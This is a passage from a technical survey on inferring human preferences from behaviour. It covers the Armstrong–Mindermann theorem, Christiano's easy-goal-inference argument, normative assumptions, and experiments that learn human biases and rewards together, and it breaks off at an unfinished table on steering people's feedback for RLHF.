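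Running a planner on its reward function produces a policy, so a few extra instructions turn a program for any pair that fits the behaviour into a program for the policy. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A few extra instructions also turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three degenerate pairs, so these are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. Suppose that the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long and each conversion adds at most 100 bits. Then every pair that fits needs at least 999,900 bits, and the creature of habit needs at most 1,000,100.

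A second result is that simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour, including the true pair, can be altered by reversing the sign of every reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is only a few symbols longer.

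Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as length, the creature of habit still does well, because they only have to follow the routine. Simplifying only the reward function also favours the creature of habit, and simplifying only the planner favours the perfect chooser. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but an observer could then treat the person as a creature of habit in some situations and a perfect chooser in the rest.

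A problem related to the degenerate perfect chooser also arises in economics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the standard model fits any behaviour perfectly if each action's reward is set to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the rewards are right.

### What remains unproved

The results on simplicity depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short conversions between pairs and policies, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem.

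A larger gap is that even if the degenerate pairs are very simple, the true pair might be no more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is more complex, because it has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice in a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

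These reasons are much weaker than the proofs. They show that the true pair is complicated, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for human behaviour, which is also complicated. If people's brains combine goals with a flawed way of pursuing them, that program might contain both, and the true pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones.

One decent reply is that the true pair also determines how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation. This is trivial to calculate for the degenerate pairs, because the perfect chooser and the creature of habit never fall short, and the perverse chooser falls short by the same amount at every step. Unless there is a short way to calculate real people's shortfalls from their behaviour, this information makes the true pair longer. Even if the true and degenerate pairs were equally long, the assistant could not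 choose between tea and water, because the true values and their opposite would have almost the same probability.

The perverse chooser is the easiest of the three to dismiss, since hardly anyone believes that people systematically pursue what they hate. The perfect chooser is a more serious problem, because under this account every bias counts as a preference. If an impatient person takes the coffee that is ready, for example, then that coffee is what they wanted.

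### Christiano's easy problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano makes a related argument without a theorem. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, and he thinks it remains wide open.

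Christiano's reason is that predictive accuracy is the wrong target. A perfect model of a person only allows a machine to imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. In the kitchen, the table shows that the person takes coffee when the tea needs four minutes, so an assistant that copies them will pour coffee. To improve on their choice, the assistant would have to know whether they were impatient or preferred coffee, which the table doesn't show. He therefore considers the model of errors "the main affair" rather than a refinement to add later.

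He doubts that such a model is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is optimising is unlikely to help, since the most probable answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values. He also thinks progress in cognitive science would probably show that the question is badly defined.

Christiano accepts that the problem is solvable in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. He gives driving from one place to another as an example, and says the approach probably fails for designing a city or running a company. This fits the evidence so far. The successful experiments in earlier sections involved merging lanes, following a car and landing a spacecraft, and in each one the researchers could list in advance the few things a person might care about.

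### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which favour one pair over another even though both produce the same policy. Observation can't confirm or refute these assumptions, so Armstrong treats them as part of the definition of what a person wants.

His essay *Normative assumptions: regret* tests the assumption that expressions of regret are accurate. In its example, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. Without further assumptions, these remarks are just more behaviour, because the person might prefer the phone and enjoy saying the opposite. An observer who assumes that expressed regret is accurate can conclude that the person prefers the sword.

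Even then, the observer can't tell whether the person is rational. They might want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at lying that they always tell the truth. To exclude this, the observer could watch whether they try to get the sword. Someone who tries to get it and then says they wanted it looks rational. They could still be rational about getting things and perverse about speaking, but that requires a more complicated planner, and increasingly so as the experiment is repeated in different forms. So simplicity helps once a normative assumption connects what people say to what they want.

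But this assumption is sometimes false. A person thanking a formal relative for a present may hide their disappointment, and someone who regrets every choice reveals little by regretting a particular one. The observer needs to know when regret is sincere, and a long list of exceptions brings back much of the original ambiguity. Armstrong suggests asking people when regret is probably sincere, but this assumes that their answers are accurate.

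An observer could also look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win his money, or to lose because she is trying to seduce him. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money, but if she reads Bob's behaviour and calls when she expects to lose, she is trying to seduce him. Both procedures can lead to the same call. But this evidence is inside Alice's head, and an observer would have to know which part of her brain represents the chance of winning.

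### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people are at least roughly competent. Shah and colleagues propose assuming that a person's planner is close to optimal, and the next section describes the method they built on this. The assumption excludes the perverse chooser and the creature of habit, whose routine would stay the same if their values changed. It can't exclude the perfect chooser, who is fully competent, so the observer must also restrict the reward function. Suppose the person takes tea when both drinks are ready and coffee when the tea needs four minutes. If only the drinks can have value, no perfect chooser would do this, so the observer can infer impatience. But if waiting can also be unpleasant, a perfect chooser could make the same choices.

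In an interview with Daniel Filan (2020), Rohin Shah agreed that learning the planner and the rewards together with no extra assumptions produces nonsense. In his team's experiments, a machine that pursued the rewards learned this way earned about zero on average, as it would have with random rewards. He compared the need for assumptions to the problem of induction. Past sunrises can't rule out an invisible god who will turn off the sun tomorrow, but people dismiss the idea as unreasonable. All learning does need assumptions, but we can check the prediction about the sun tomorrow, whereas no future choice can help us decide between two accounts of the tea drinker that predict all the same choices.

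A second reply starts from the fact that people regularly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. An observer could use those assumptions too. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) relies on people's skill at inferring others' preferences in simple, familiar situations, and compares its model's explanations with the ones people give.

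In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) look for a more systematic way to restrict the possible planners. They turn to resource rationality, the theory that many biases result from sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for example, save people from having to plan. An observer could consider only planners that make good use of limited computation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that this, unlike a preference for simplicity, may avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had already called the approach extremely difficult in practice, and objected that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. It also has trouble ruling out the degenerate perfect chooser, who needs hardly any computation to pick the action with the highest immediate reward, so the observer must also limit what people might want.

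Sometimes the observer knows the goal. The survey of dynamic discrete choice cites a study of professional tennis players. The researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win, so they could infer what the players believed about their serves. An observer could learn a person's biases from such tasks and then use them to interpret the person's other behaviour. That works only if the biases carry over to other tasks, but Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

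The theorem still applies if an observer asks people what they want, because a complete policy already includes what a person would say in answer to any question. The perverse chooser who hates tea may also say the opposite of what they mean. A second essay by Armstrong, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, makes clear that trusting people's answers is a normative assumption. It is a very reasonable one, but like the other replies to the theorem, it accepts the result and adds an assumption that behaviour alone cannot provide.

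### Where knowledge of a bias has to come from

Chan and colleagues call for more work on learning models of irrationality. Their results are compatible with the theorem because they gave the observer the planner. An observer without the planner may learn much less from the same choices.

The optimist from the earlier section shows why this matters. A rational person who values coffee at 2 switches from coffee to the machine when the chance of tea reaches two-thirds. An optimist with ω = 0.89 who values coffee at 2.9 switches at the same point, because they treat a two-thirds chance of tea as a 97% chance. No choice between coffee and a machine of this kind can distinguish them. But a machine that gives tea 80% of the time is really worth 2.4 to both, so an assistant should use it for the first person and pour coffee for the second. An observer who knows how optimistic the person is can work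 out how much they value coffee from the switching point.

Psychology could supply that knowledge, but psychologists need normative assumptions too. People often prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day. Researchers treat this reversal as a bias because they assume that people want the money for much the same reasons on both occasions. A perfectly rational person who enjoyed being paid on the day they were asked would make the same choices. Hardly anyone would take that explanation seriously, but rejecting it requires an assumption about what people want, because the choices fit both explanations.

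## Methods that learn biases and preferences together

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an observer who wants to learn a person's biases along with their preferences has to assume something that behaviour can't confirm. Existing methods differ in how much they assume about the person's planner. The strictest methods fix the planner's form and estimate one number. Less strict methods select from a short list of known biases, and the most flexible train a neural network to imitate whatever planner the person has.

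### Fitting one number

How often a person chooses one option over another depends only on β multiplied by the gap in value between them. If someone picks tea over coffee 62% of the time, the gap could be 1 with a β of 0.5, or 0.5 with a β of 1.

A task with known rewards can separate β from the strength of the person's preference. The assistant might show the person two piles of tokens, one worth 1 point more than the other, and ask them to pick the better one at a glance. If they get it right 62% of the time, β is 0.5, and the gap between tea and coffee is 1 point. This assumes the person chooses drinks as carefully as tokens.

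An observer can also fix the unit by convention, for instance by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Liu, 2026) estimates a person's utility function and the scale of their errors together from pairwise comparisons, which makes sense only once the unit is fixed.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) calibrate β separately for three kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, the person does the task. In a comparison, they say which of two routes is better. In an emergency stop, they look at a robot's planned route and choose where it should halt. For each kind, the researchers give the person four reward functions to pursue, one at a time, and collect five responses for each. They find the β that makes these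 20 responses most probable. Then they collect five responses about a reward function the observer doesn't know and apply Bayes' rule with the fitted β to infer it.

In simulated grid worlds with 1,000 candidate reward functions, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. It worked much better than the common default of β = 1 when the demonstrator was very noisy.

Assuming too high a β did more harm than assuming too low a β. Suppose a person values tea 1 above coffee but takes coffee once by mistake. An observer that assumes β = 1 treats this as 2.7-to-1 evidence that coffee is worth 1 more than tea rather than 1 less. An observer that assumes β = 10 treats it as 22,000-to-1 evidence. Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong β is harmless applies to unlimited data and an observer free to rescale the rewards, whereas with five responses and a fixed list of candidates, a single mistake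 read as a deliberate choice can decide the answer.

Ghosal and colleagues also asked whether a fitted β can make up for a bias that the observer hasn't modelled. Fitting β helped with short-sighted demonstrators and with those who cared too much about the best single moment, but not with optimists. This is partly because the best-fitting β for an optimist changed with the reward function, so a value calibrated on one task was wrong for the next. For a short-sighted demonstrator, the best-fitting β stayed much the same across reward functions.

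Even when the fitted β helped, an observer that knew the real bias often did far better. At one extreme setting of short-sightedness, the Boltzmann formula could match the demonstrator's behaviour closely with any of the sampled reward functions, and about equally well with each, so a good fit was almost no evidence of which one was right.

### Which questions to ask, and whom

A fitted β also helps an observer decide whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the person was careful, but less informative when the person was very noisy. A demonstration can reveal more because it is a choice among all possible routes. But someone who chooses almost at random from that many routes will usually pick one that has little to do with the question, whereas a comparison lets the observer select two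 relevant routes.

The researchers tried this with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They then fitted β on four of the reward functions and inferred the fifth. The fitted β improved inferences from demonstrations, which slippery controls made difficult to give. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the observer could choose between the two kinds of feedback, because the fitted β led it to avoid demonstrations.

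The researchers in this experiment knew the participants' reward function because they had assigned it. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to do outside such settings. They suggest that an observer could instead estimate β from ordinary behaviour by averaging over the rewards the person might have, but the average would depend on the observer's prior about how large those rewards are.

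With several people, the observer doesn't need calibration if everyone wants the same things. In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) show that comparisons then identify the ratios between people's values of β. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio of tea to coffee choices is 1 for one person and 0.5 for a colleague. If they value the drinks identically, the first person's β must be twice the colleague's. The observer can partly check this assumption with a second pair, coffee and water. Logarithms of 2 and 1 would fit the same factor of two, but 2 and 3 would mean that the two people want different things or that the Boltzmann formula is wrong.

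Knowing the ratios lets the observer give more weight to careful people, but it doesn't reveal the absolute size of anyone's β. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, face the same limit when they estimate β from a single pair of items that everyone compares. They use the estimates to decide whom to ask, weighing how much the observer would learn from each answer against its cost. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates rewards and reliability together for paid online workers, some of whom answer carelessly to earn more.

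Some people may give wrong answers on purpose. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn a shared reward function and a measure of trust for each person, so that the observer can reverse a saboteur's answers. A saboteur is a perverse chooser within a group, with a negative β in a Boltzmann model. The observer can learn from the comparisons who disagrees with whom, but has to assume that the majority is honest.

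β may also vary with the situation, for instance if the person is half asleep at breakfast and alert at lunch. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single number with a function of the state. The extra freedom has a price. Suppose the person chooses between tea and coffee at breakfast and between soup and salad at lunch, with the same frequencies. With one β for the whole day, the observer can conclude that the two gaps in value are equal. With a separate β for each meal, the lunch gap could be ten times the breakfast gap, and nothing in the choices would rule this out.

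### Choosing from a list of named biases

A single β can't represent someone who makes the same mistake every time. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman let the observer explain a person's choices in several ways: random error, false beliefs, and hyperbolic discounting by someone who may or may not foresee their own impatience. The observer estimates all of these together with the person's preferences.

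Their formula for the value of action a in state s, seen from d steps away, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where U is the undiscounted reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. The constant k sets how impatient they are. A naive planner, like the gym member who never exercises, predicts a′ using today's distance, d + 1. A sophisticated planner uses a delay of zero, which is what it will be when they get there.

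In the main example, a person walks to lunch. A vegetarian café is five minutes away, and the route passes a doughnut shop after three minutes. Another branch of the same doughnut chain is two minutes away in the other direction. A six-minute detour leads to the café without passing either shop. The café is worth 24 to the person and doughnuts are worth 10, with k = 1.

| Where the person is | Option | Value to them |
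|---|---|---|
| At the start | Nearest doughnuts, 2 minutes | 10 / 3 = 3.3 |
| At the start | Café by the direct route, 5 minutes | 24 / 6 = 4 |
| At the start | Café by the detour, 6 minutes | 24 / 7 = 3.4 |
| At the door of the second shop | Doughnuts now | 10 |
| At the door of the second shop | Café, 2 more minutes | 24 / 3 = 8 |

The naive person sets out for the café by the direct route and ends up eating doughnuts. The sophisticated person knows this would happen, so they choose between the nearest doughnuts and the detour, and take the detour.

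An observer that doesn't consider these biases can explain either walk only by assuming a lot of random error, because someone who wanted doughnuts would have gone to the nearer branch and someone who wanted the café would have walked straight there. An observer that does consider them can estimate how much more the person values the café. If k is 1 and there is no random error, the naive walk implies that the café is worth between two and three times as much as doughnuts. At less than twice, the person would have gone to the nearer branch, and at more than three times, they would have walked past the shop. The detour narrows the range to between 2.33 and 3.

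In practice the observer doesn't know k either. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman therefore describe a possible person by their utilities, their beliefs, their type of discounting, k, and their level of random error. They give each quantity a uniform prior over a limited range and divide the ranges into a grid. The program calculates the probability of the observed walk for each combination and applies Bayes' rule. It can distinguish bias from preference because the model assumes that only restaurants can be rewarding, which excludes people who enjoy long walks.

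The researchers compared the program's results with the judgements of people who saw the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information, and had themselves seen two earlier trips that suggested the walker preferred the café. They rated temptation the most plausible explanation, above a wish for variety or a liking for long walks. In a second experiment, people didn't know what the walker knew, and wrote their own explanations. Their three most common explanations matched the program's top three, and in both cases false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above impatience. For example, someone who reached the café by the long way round might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Temptation ranks lower partly because it explains the walk only if the value of the café falls within a narrow range.

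In the last experiment, the walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the detour. The program put the probability that they preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of 50 people agreed. A version of the program that did not allow for impatience inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so people may have been evenly split, which makes the program's match with human judgement less impressive. The walker was also fictional, with no real preferences to check the answers against, so these experiments can show that the program's conclusions are somewhat like people's, but not that either are correct.

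Researchers can add other biases to the list if they can write them down as a model of choice. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) did this for context effects. In these effects, the value people see in one option depends on what else is on offer, which the Boltzmann formula rules out.

### Learning the whole planner

A list of biases can't include ones that nobody has thought of. In the 2019 study introduced in the last section, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They used a value iteration network, a neural network built to repeat something like the Bellman update. The network takes a map and a reward for each square and returns a policy. Training can either adjust the network to fit a known reward function, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its policy matches the demonstrator's.

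Their Algorithm 1 first trains the network on 7,000 tasks in which the observer knows what the person wants, so that the network learns how the person turns rewards into actions, biases included. It then freezes the network and finds the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in 1,000 other tasks. The known rewards make it possible to distinguish a perverse chooser from a rational one, because the perverse chooser would head for the squares with the lowest rewards.

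Algorithm 2 has no known rewards, so it assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network on 7,000 simulated policies from a perfect chooser. It then uses this network to make a first guess at the person's rewards in all 8,000 tasks, and adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Because this training starts near a competent planner, it tends to settle on an explanation close to that planner when several fit the behaviour equally well.

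Both algorithms also need the person to plan in the same way in every task.

The tests used 14 × 14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Five of the simulated demonstrators had biases: naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, a short planning horizon, overconfidence about where a move would lead, and underconfidence. A sixth was optimal, and each of the six also had a noisy version. The table gives the reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

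| Method | Optimal demonstrator | Five biases, no noise | Five biases, with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87.3% | 86.4% | 55.1% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 73.9% | 74.8% | 83.6% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.9% | 86.5% | 92.7% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 | 88.5% | 86.6% | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner that ignores the biases | 98.1% | 95.3% | 56.0% | 71.9% |

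Averaged over all 12 demonstrators, learning the planner worked better than assuming one when both methods used the same kind of network. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that this benefit was small compared with the performance lost by using a network that only approximates planning. They measured that loss with the optimal demonstrator, for which an exact planner recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, about 10 percentage points more than either algorithm.

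The results for the noiseless biased demonstrators support the same point more strongly. Learning their biases gained almost nothing over assuming they were optimal, while an exact planner that ignored the biases gained about 9 points. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because most of these demonstrators eventually reached the best square. An observer who knows where that square is can go there and stay, even if it is wrong about the other squares. Doing well on the test therefore depends mostly on finding the favourite, which is the easiest part of someone's preferences to infer.

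With noise, the exact planner fell to 56.0% for biased demonstrators, far behind Algorithm 1's 92.7%. The planner's results were close to those of the network that assumed optimal choice, which suggests that it allowed for too little random error. The conclusion that approximate planning hurts results more than learning the bias helps them is therefore fair for demonstrators who make few random errors, but not for the noisy ones in the same study.

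Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after they rearranged the walls. A version of Algorithm 2 without the near-optimal starting point predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, more than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were worth only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the moves, partly because several moves were often equally good, but its inferred rewards were worth 98.1%. Choosing the method with the most accurate predictions would therefore have meant choosing one that learned very little about what the demonstrator wanted.

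### Mistaken beliefs about how things work

Learning one part of the planner is easier than learning all of it. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that a person plans well but misunderstands what their actions do. Suppose a new colleague has mixed up the buttons on a drinks machine. When someone asks them to fetch a tea, they press the left button, which dispenses coffee. An assistant watching them knows they were trying to get tea, so it learns that they think the left button is for tea. If they later press that button to get their own drink, the assistant can infer that they want tea, even though they get coffee.

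For longer tasks, the method searches for beliefs about the dynamics under which the person's actions would have been nearly optimal. It uses behaviour on tasks with known rewards to jointly fit these beliefs and the values Q that the person would place on each action given them. It makes the observed actions as probable as possible under the Boltzmann formula, while using a version of the Bellman equation to keep the values consistent with the beliefs. The observer then uses the learned beliefs in ordinary IRL to infer rewards on new tasks.

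One task isn't enough to infer the colleague's beliefs, because if the colleague only ever fetches tea, the observer could conclude that the colleague thinks every button dispenses tea. Several tasks with different goals rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the colleague's behavior in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce. This helped when the person's confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied from place to place.

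Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on a 7 × 7 grid, with simulated people whose direction buttons were scrambled. Standard IRL couldn't recover their rewards when it assumed that they understood the buttons, but it could when it used the beliefs learned in the first stage. A rival method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues see this as support for Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

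Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, with nine possible landing sites. Their steering made more sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers built an assistant that worked out what each player expected an action to do, then took the action that would have that effect in the real game. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a scale of 1 to 7, their agreement that the craft had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

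This is good evidence that the assistant was useful, but weaker evidence that it had identified the players' real beliefs. The assistant also slowed the craft by 30% on average, which might have helped players whatever they believed. The researchers didn't try to infer any of these players' rewards.

### Habits

The Boltzmann model of choice assumes that a person's errors are independent of one another. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that people tend to repeat their errors. If someone walks to work by a longer route four days in a row, most of us would expect them to take it again on the fifth. A Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route, given that the person wants to arrive quickly.

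Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the formula to whole policies instead of single choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where J(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average. Better policies are more likely, but once a person has a policy, they stick to it. Each action is then evidence about which policy they have.

Suppose a person values tea at 3 and coffee at 2, and there are only two possible policies: taking tea nine mornings in ten, or coffee nine mornings in ten. For simplicity, let J be the average reward per morning, which is 2.9 for the first policy and 2.1 for the second. With β = 1, the person has a 31% chance of following the coffee policy, so the model's probability of coffee on the first morning is 35%. If the person takes coffee on the first four mornings, the probability for the fifth rises to 90%. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model, it is 27% every morning,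 whatever the person chose before.

Real tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that turns a random list of numbers into a policy, so that different lists produce different habits. The training rewards policies for doing well and for being varied, and needs no human data. To predict a real person's next action, the method either infers which lists fit their actions so far or uses a second network trained to predict the action directly.

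They tested the method on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's moves no better than chance. After less than three minutes of play, the new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people playing in the same layout.

The players' reward function was known, so this was a test of prediction. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that better predictions should lead to better inferences about rewards, and that an observer can't infer the right rewards with a model that predicts behavior poorly even when given those rewards. Shah and colleagues' exact planner is a counterexample to the second claim, at least for an optimal demonstrator.

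A model that allows for habits may make the assistant less certain about preferences. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the person values tea at 3 and coffee at 2 or the reverse. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model, ten coffees in a row are 22,000 to 1 evidence that the person prefers coffee. With the two habits above, they are only 2.2 to 1 evidence, and further coffees add nothing, because a tea lover with a coffee habit would also keep taking coffee. If people do have habits, this caution is correct. To learn more, the assistant would have to see the person choose in situations where they might have a different habit.

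### What people pay attention to

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain people's errors by what they notice. A driver can't think about every object on the road, so in this model they plan with a simplified picture that leaves some out. Drivers are more likely to use a picture if it contains few objects and if it leads to a plan that works well in reality. Biases also affect which objects they leave out. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice.

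To estimate these biases, the observer calculates the best plan for every picture the driver might have had in mind, and how probable the observed driving would be under that plan. It weights each probability by how likely a driver with a given set of biases would be to form that picture, then adds up the results. It looks for the biases that give the highest total.

In a small simulated driving task, the penalty was 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the trip. Using 125 trips from each of 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered a bias about cones well but a bias about parked cars less reliably. Ignoring a parked car risks such a large penalty that the model predicts nearly every driver will notice it, whatever their bias.

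Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who ignored ice as someone who liked driving on it. They let it include a bonus for ice, an extra bonus for ice between cones, random errors and a different discount rate. The best-fitting model still drove erratically and mostly avoided an ice patch that the real driver often crossed. Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect chooser could still have explained the driving, but when only a few things could be rewarding, ignoring ice and liking it led to different driving.

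The larger test used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while a program drove the car under study with attention biases that the researchers had chosen. All 215 drivers tested were simulated in this way, and about 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate each one's biases. The observer was also given the reward function, and Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and biases together to future work.

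### What each method needs

| Method | What breaks the tie | Data needed | Tested on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | Boltzmann errors, with the same β in calibration and use | 20 responses with known rewards for each kind of feedback | Simulations and 7 people | Better than β = 1 for noisy demonstrations; no gain for optimists |
| Yamagata and colleagues | Everyone wants the same things | Comparisons by several people | An action-advice task | Finds the ratios between people's β |
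| *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* | The bias is on a short list | One to three walks | Fictional walkers, with people as judges | Explanations similar to people's |
| Shah and colleagues, Algorithm 1 | Same planning in every task | 7,000 tasks with known rewards | Simulations | 89.5% of the maximum reward |
| Shah and colleagues, Algorithm 2 | Same planning, close to optimal | 8,000 tasks without known rewards | Simulations | 86.4% of the maximum reward |
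| Reddy and colleagues | Good planning with fixed, mistaken beliefs | Several tasks with known rewards | Simulations for rewards; 12 people for beliefs | Recovers rewards that standard IRL misses |
| Laidlaw and Dragan | Known rewards | A few minutes of behaviour | Recordings of real players | Good predictions; no preferences inferred |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Known rewards and a short list of attention biases | About 12 minutes of driving | Simulated drivers in recorded traffic | Recovers most biases; no preferences inferred |

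Most of these methods learn a person's biases from tasks in which the observer knows what the person wants, as in the study of tennis players. What they learn then has to carry over to other tasks, and it may not carry over far. Ghosal and colleagues' seven users were much more careful when comparing routes than when demonstrating them, even though both tasks used the same kind of grid. How hastily someone grabs tokens may be a poor guide to how hastily they choose a drink, and a worse guide to how they choose a job.

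## What has been shown with real people and with feedback for language models

Chan and colleagues wrote their simulated demonstrators' reward functions, so they could check the observer's answer against the truth, but nobody can do that with a real person's own preferences.

Experimenters have two ways around this problem. They can give people a goal and test whether the observer recovers it, as Hong and colleagues did when they chose where to put the landing pad. Or they can let people pursue their own goals and test predictions of their new choices, as in the driving and response-time experiments. The drawback of the first method is that people may not fully adopt a goal that someone else gives them, and they may make different mistakes when pursuing their own. The drawback of the second is that a model can predict choices well and still infer poor rewards, as when Shah and colleagues'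 best predictor of an optimal demonstrator's moves inferred almost worthless ones.

### A delivery game

Knox and colleagues told people to make as much money as possible in a game where a van drives around a 10 × 10 map. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either one ends the trip. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick, while a coin adds $1 and a roadblock takes $1 away. After some practice, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

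They then compared two models of how people judged the drives. One used the summed reward of each drive, and the other used regret, which is how far a drive falls short of the best available moves. Suppose every move costs $1, and one drive goes two squares towards the destination while the other goes two squares away. Both cost $2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer each drive half the time. But the second drive has wasted two moves and needs two more to undo them, so its regret is $4. At β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first drive 98% of the time.

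The regret model predicted people's answers better than the summed-reward model did. Its average prediction loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each person's answer) was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer the person gave, so even the regret model left most of the variation unexplained.

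The regret model also led to better inferences about the dollar values. When the observer had about 180 answers or more, both models always produced nearly optimal driving, but driving based on the regret model usually earned slightly more. With between 18 and 90 answers, the regret model produced nearly optimal driving more often. If anything, the comparison favored the summed reward model, because the researchers had collected some of the data only to help that model. Without those extra comparisons, the summed reward model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

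This is good evidence that the observer's behavioural model matters with real people. It doesn't show that biased people reveal more than unbiased ones, because both models used the same answers.

One of Knox and colleagues' simulations comes closer to that comparison. In 100 randomly generated delivery games, they simulated judges who used regret and judges who looked only at summed reward, which is short-sighted because it ignores where a drive leaves the van. The observer was given the correct model of each kind of judge. It learned to drive nearly optimally in more of the games when the judges used regret, whatever the amount of data and whether or not the judges made random errors. So a known bias doesn't reliably help, even in simulation.

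### Teaching people to fit the model

An observer could ask people to choose the way its model assumes, rather than improve the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on rewards learned from people's judgements.) They steered some people towards summed reward and others towards regret, and compared each group with people they had not steered.

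In the first experiment, people saw each drive's summed reward or regret next to it. This would be impossible in practice, because calculating either number requires the reward function that the observer is trying to learn. In the second, people were taught to calculate the number themselves. Some were also taught in the delivery game and tested in a different game, about a spaceship. The last method changed only the wording of the question. One group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?", while the comparison group was asked which path they preferred.

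| Method | People per group | Steered towards summed reward | Steered towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
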